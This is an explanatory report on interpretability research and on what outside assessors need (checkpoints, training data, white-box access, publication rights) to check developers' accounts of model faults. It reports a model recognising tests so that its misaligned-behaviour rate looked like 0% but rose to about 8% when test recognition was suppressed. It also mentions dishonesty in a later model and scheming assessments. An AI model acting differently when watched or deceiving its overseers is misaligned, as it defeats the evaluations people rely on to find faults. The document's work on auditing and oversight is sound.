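Even with complete access, an assessor would find that interpretability researchers disagree about what their tools can achieve. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science.

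The DeepMind researchers give practical reasons. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well the features rebuilt activations, but they learned little from better scores about what an SAE could be used for. Their prediction that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data also proved mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommend starting with prompts, probes and steering for a known problem.

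Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had got better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only a rough understanding of one concept to discover that the 0% result was falsely reassuring.

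Some readers of the post thought the DeepMind team was giving up too early. One objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would be used. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team wants some researchers to keep pursuing the ambitious goal, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it.

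Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most neurons are legible, contrary to the usual view that single neurons are hard to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

One way to test whether most of a model can be read would be to choose neurons at random, write a description of each, and have someone predict from the descriptions when the neurons will be active on new text. Random selection matters because a few hundred well-understood neurons could be the easy ones. Even accurate predictions would not show how the neurons work together, so an assessor might still be unable to explain why the model fails. The result matters a great deal to overseers because, if most of a model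 can be read, an assessor could eventually look for faults nobody has thought of, whereas partial methods are better for checking a fault that someone already suspects.

### What outsiders need in order to check a developer's account

To find out what a stage of training changed, an assessor needs the checkpoint from just before that stage. Apollo Research has already made this kind of comparison to some extent. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier, pre-release versions. The Hugging Face investigators could not make such a comparison. Developers have to keep these checkpoints in runnable form for as long as an investigation might need them.

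Finding the cause also requires the training data. For reinforcement learning, this means the tasks, the rewards and a good sample of transcripts. Without this data, nobody outside Anthropic can check its explanation of the dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7.

White-box methods also need weights or activations, but the developer doesn't have to hand these over. It can run the assessor's code on its own machines and return the results, provided the assessor can verify that the code ran on the right model. The work also takes time and computing power, particularly with tools such as introspection adapters.

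Finally, assessors need the right to publish what they found, what they looked for without success, and what the developer wouldn't let them examine. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers supplied their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Such an arrangement can produce a valuable report, but if a company can also withhold the fact that it removed something, readers can't tell whether the assessor found no problem or the company removed the finding.
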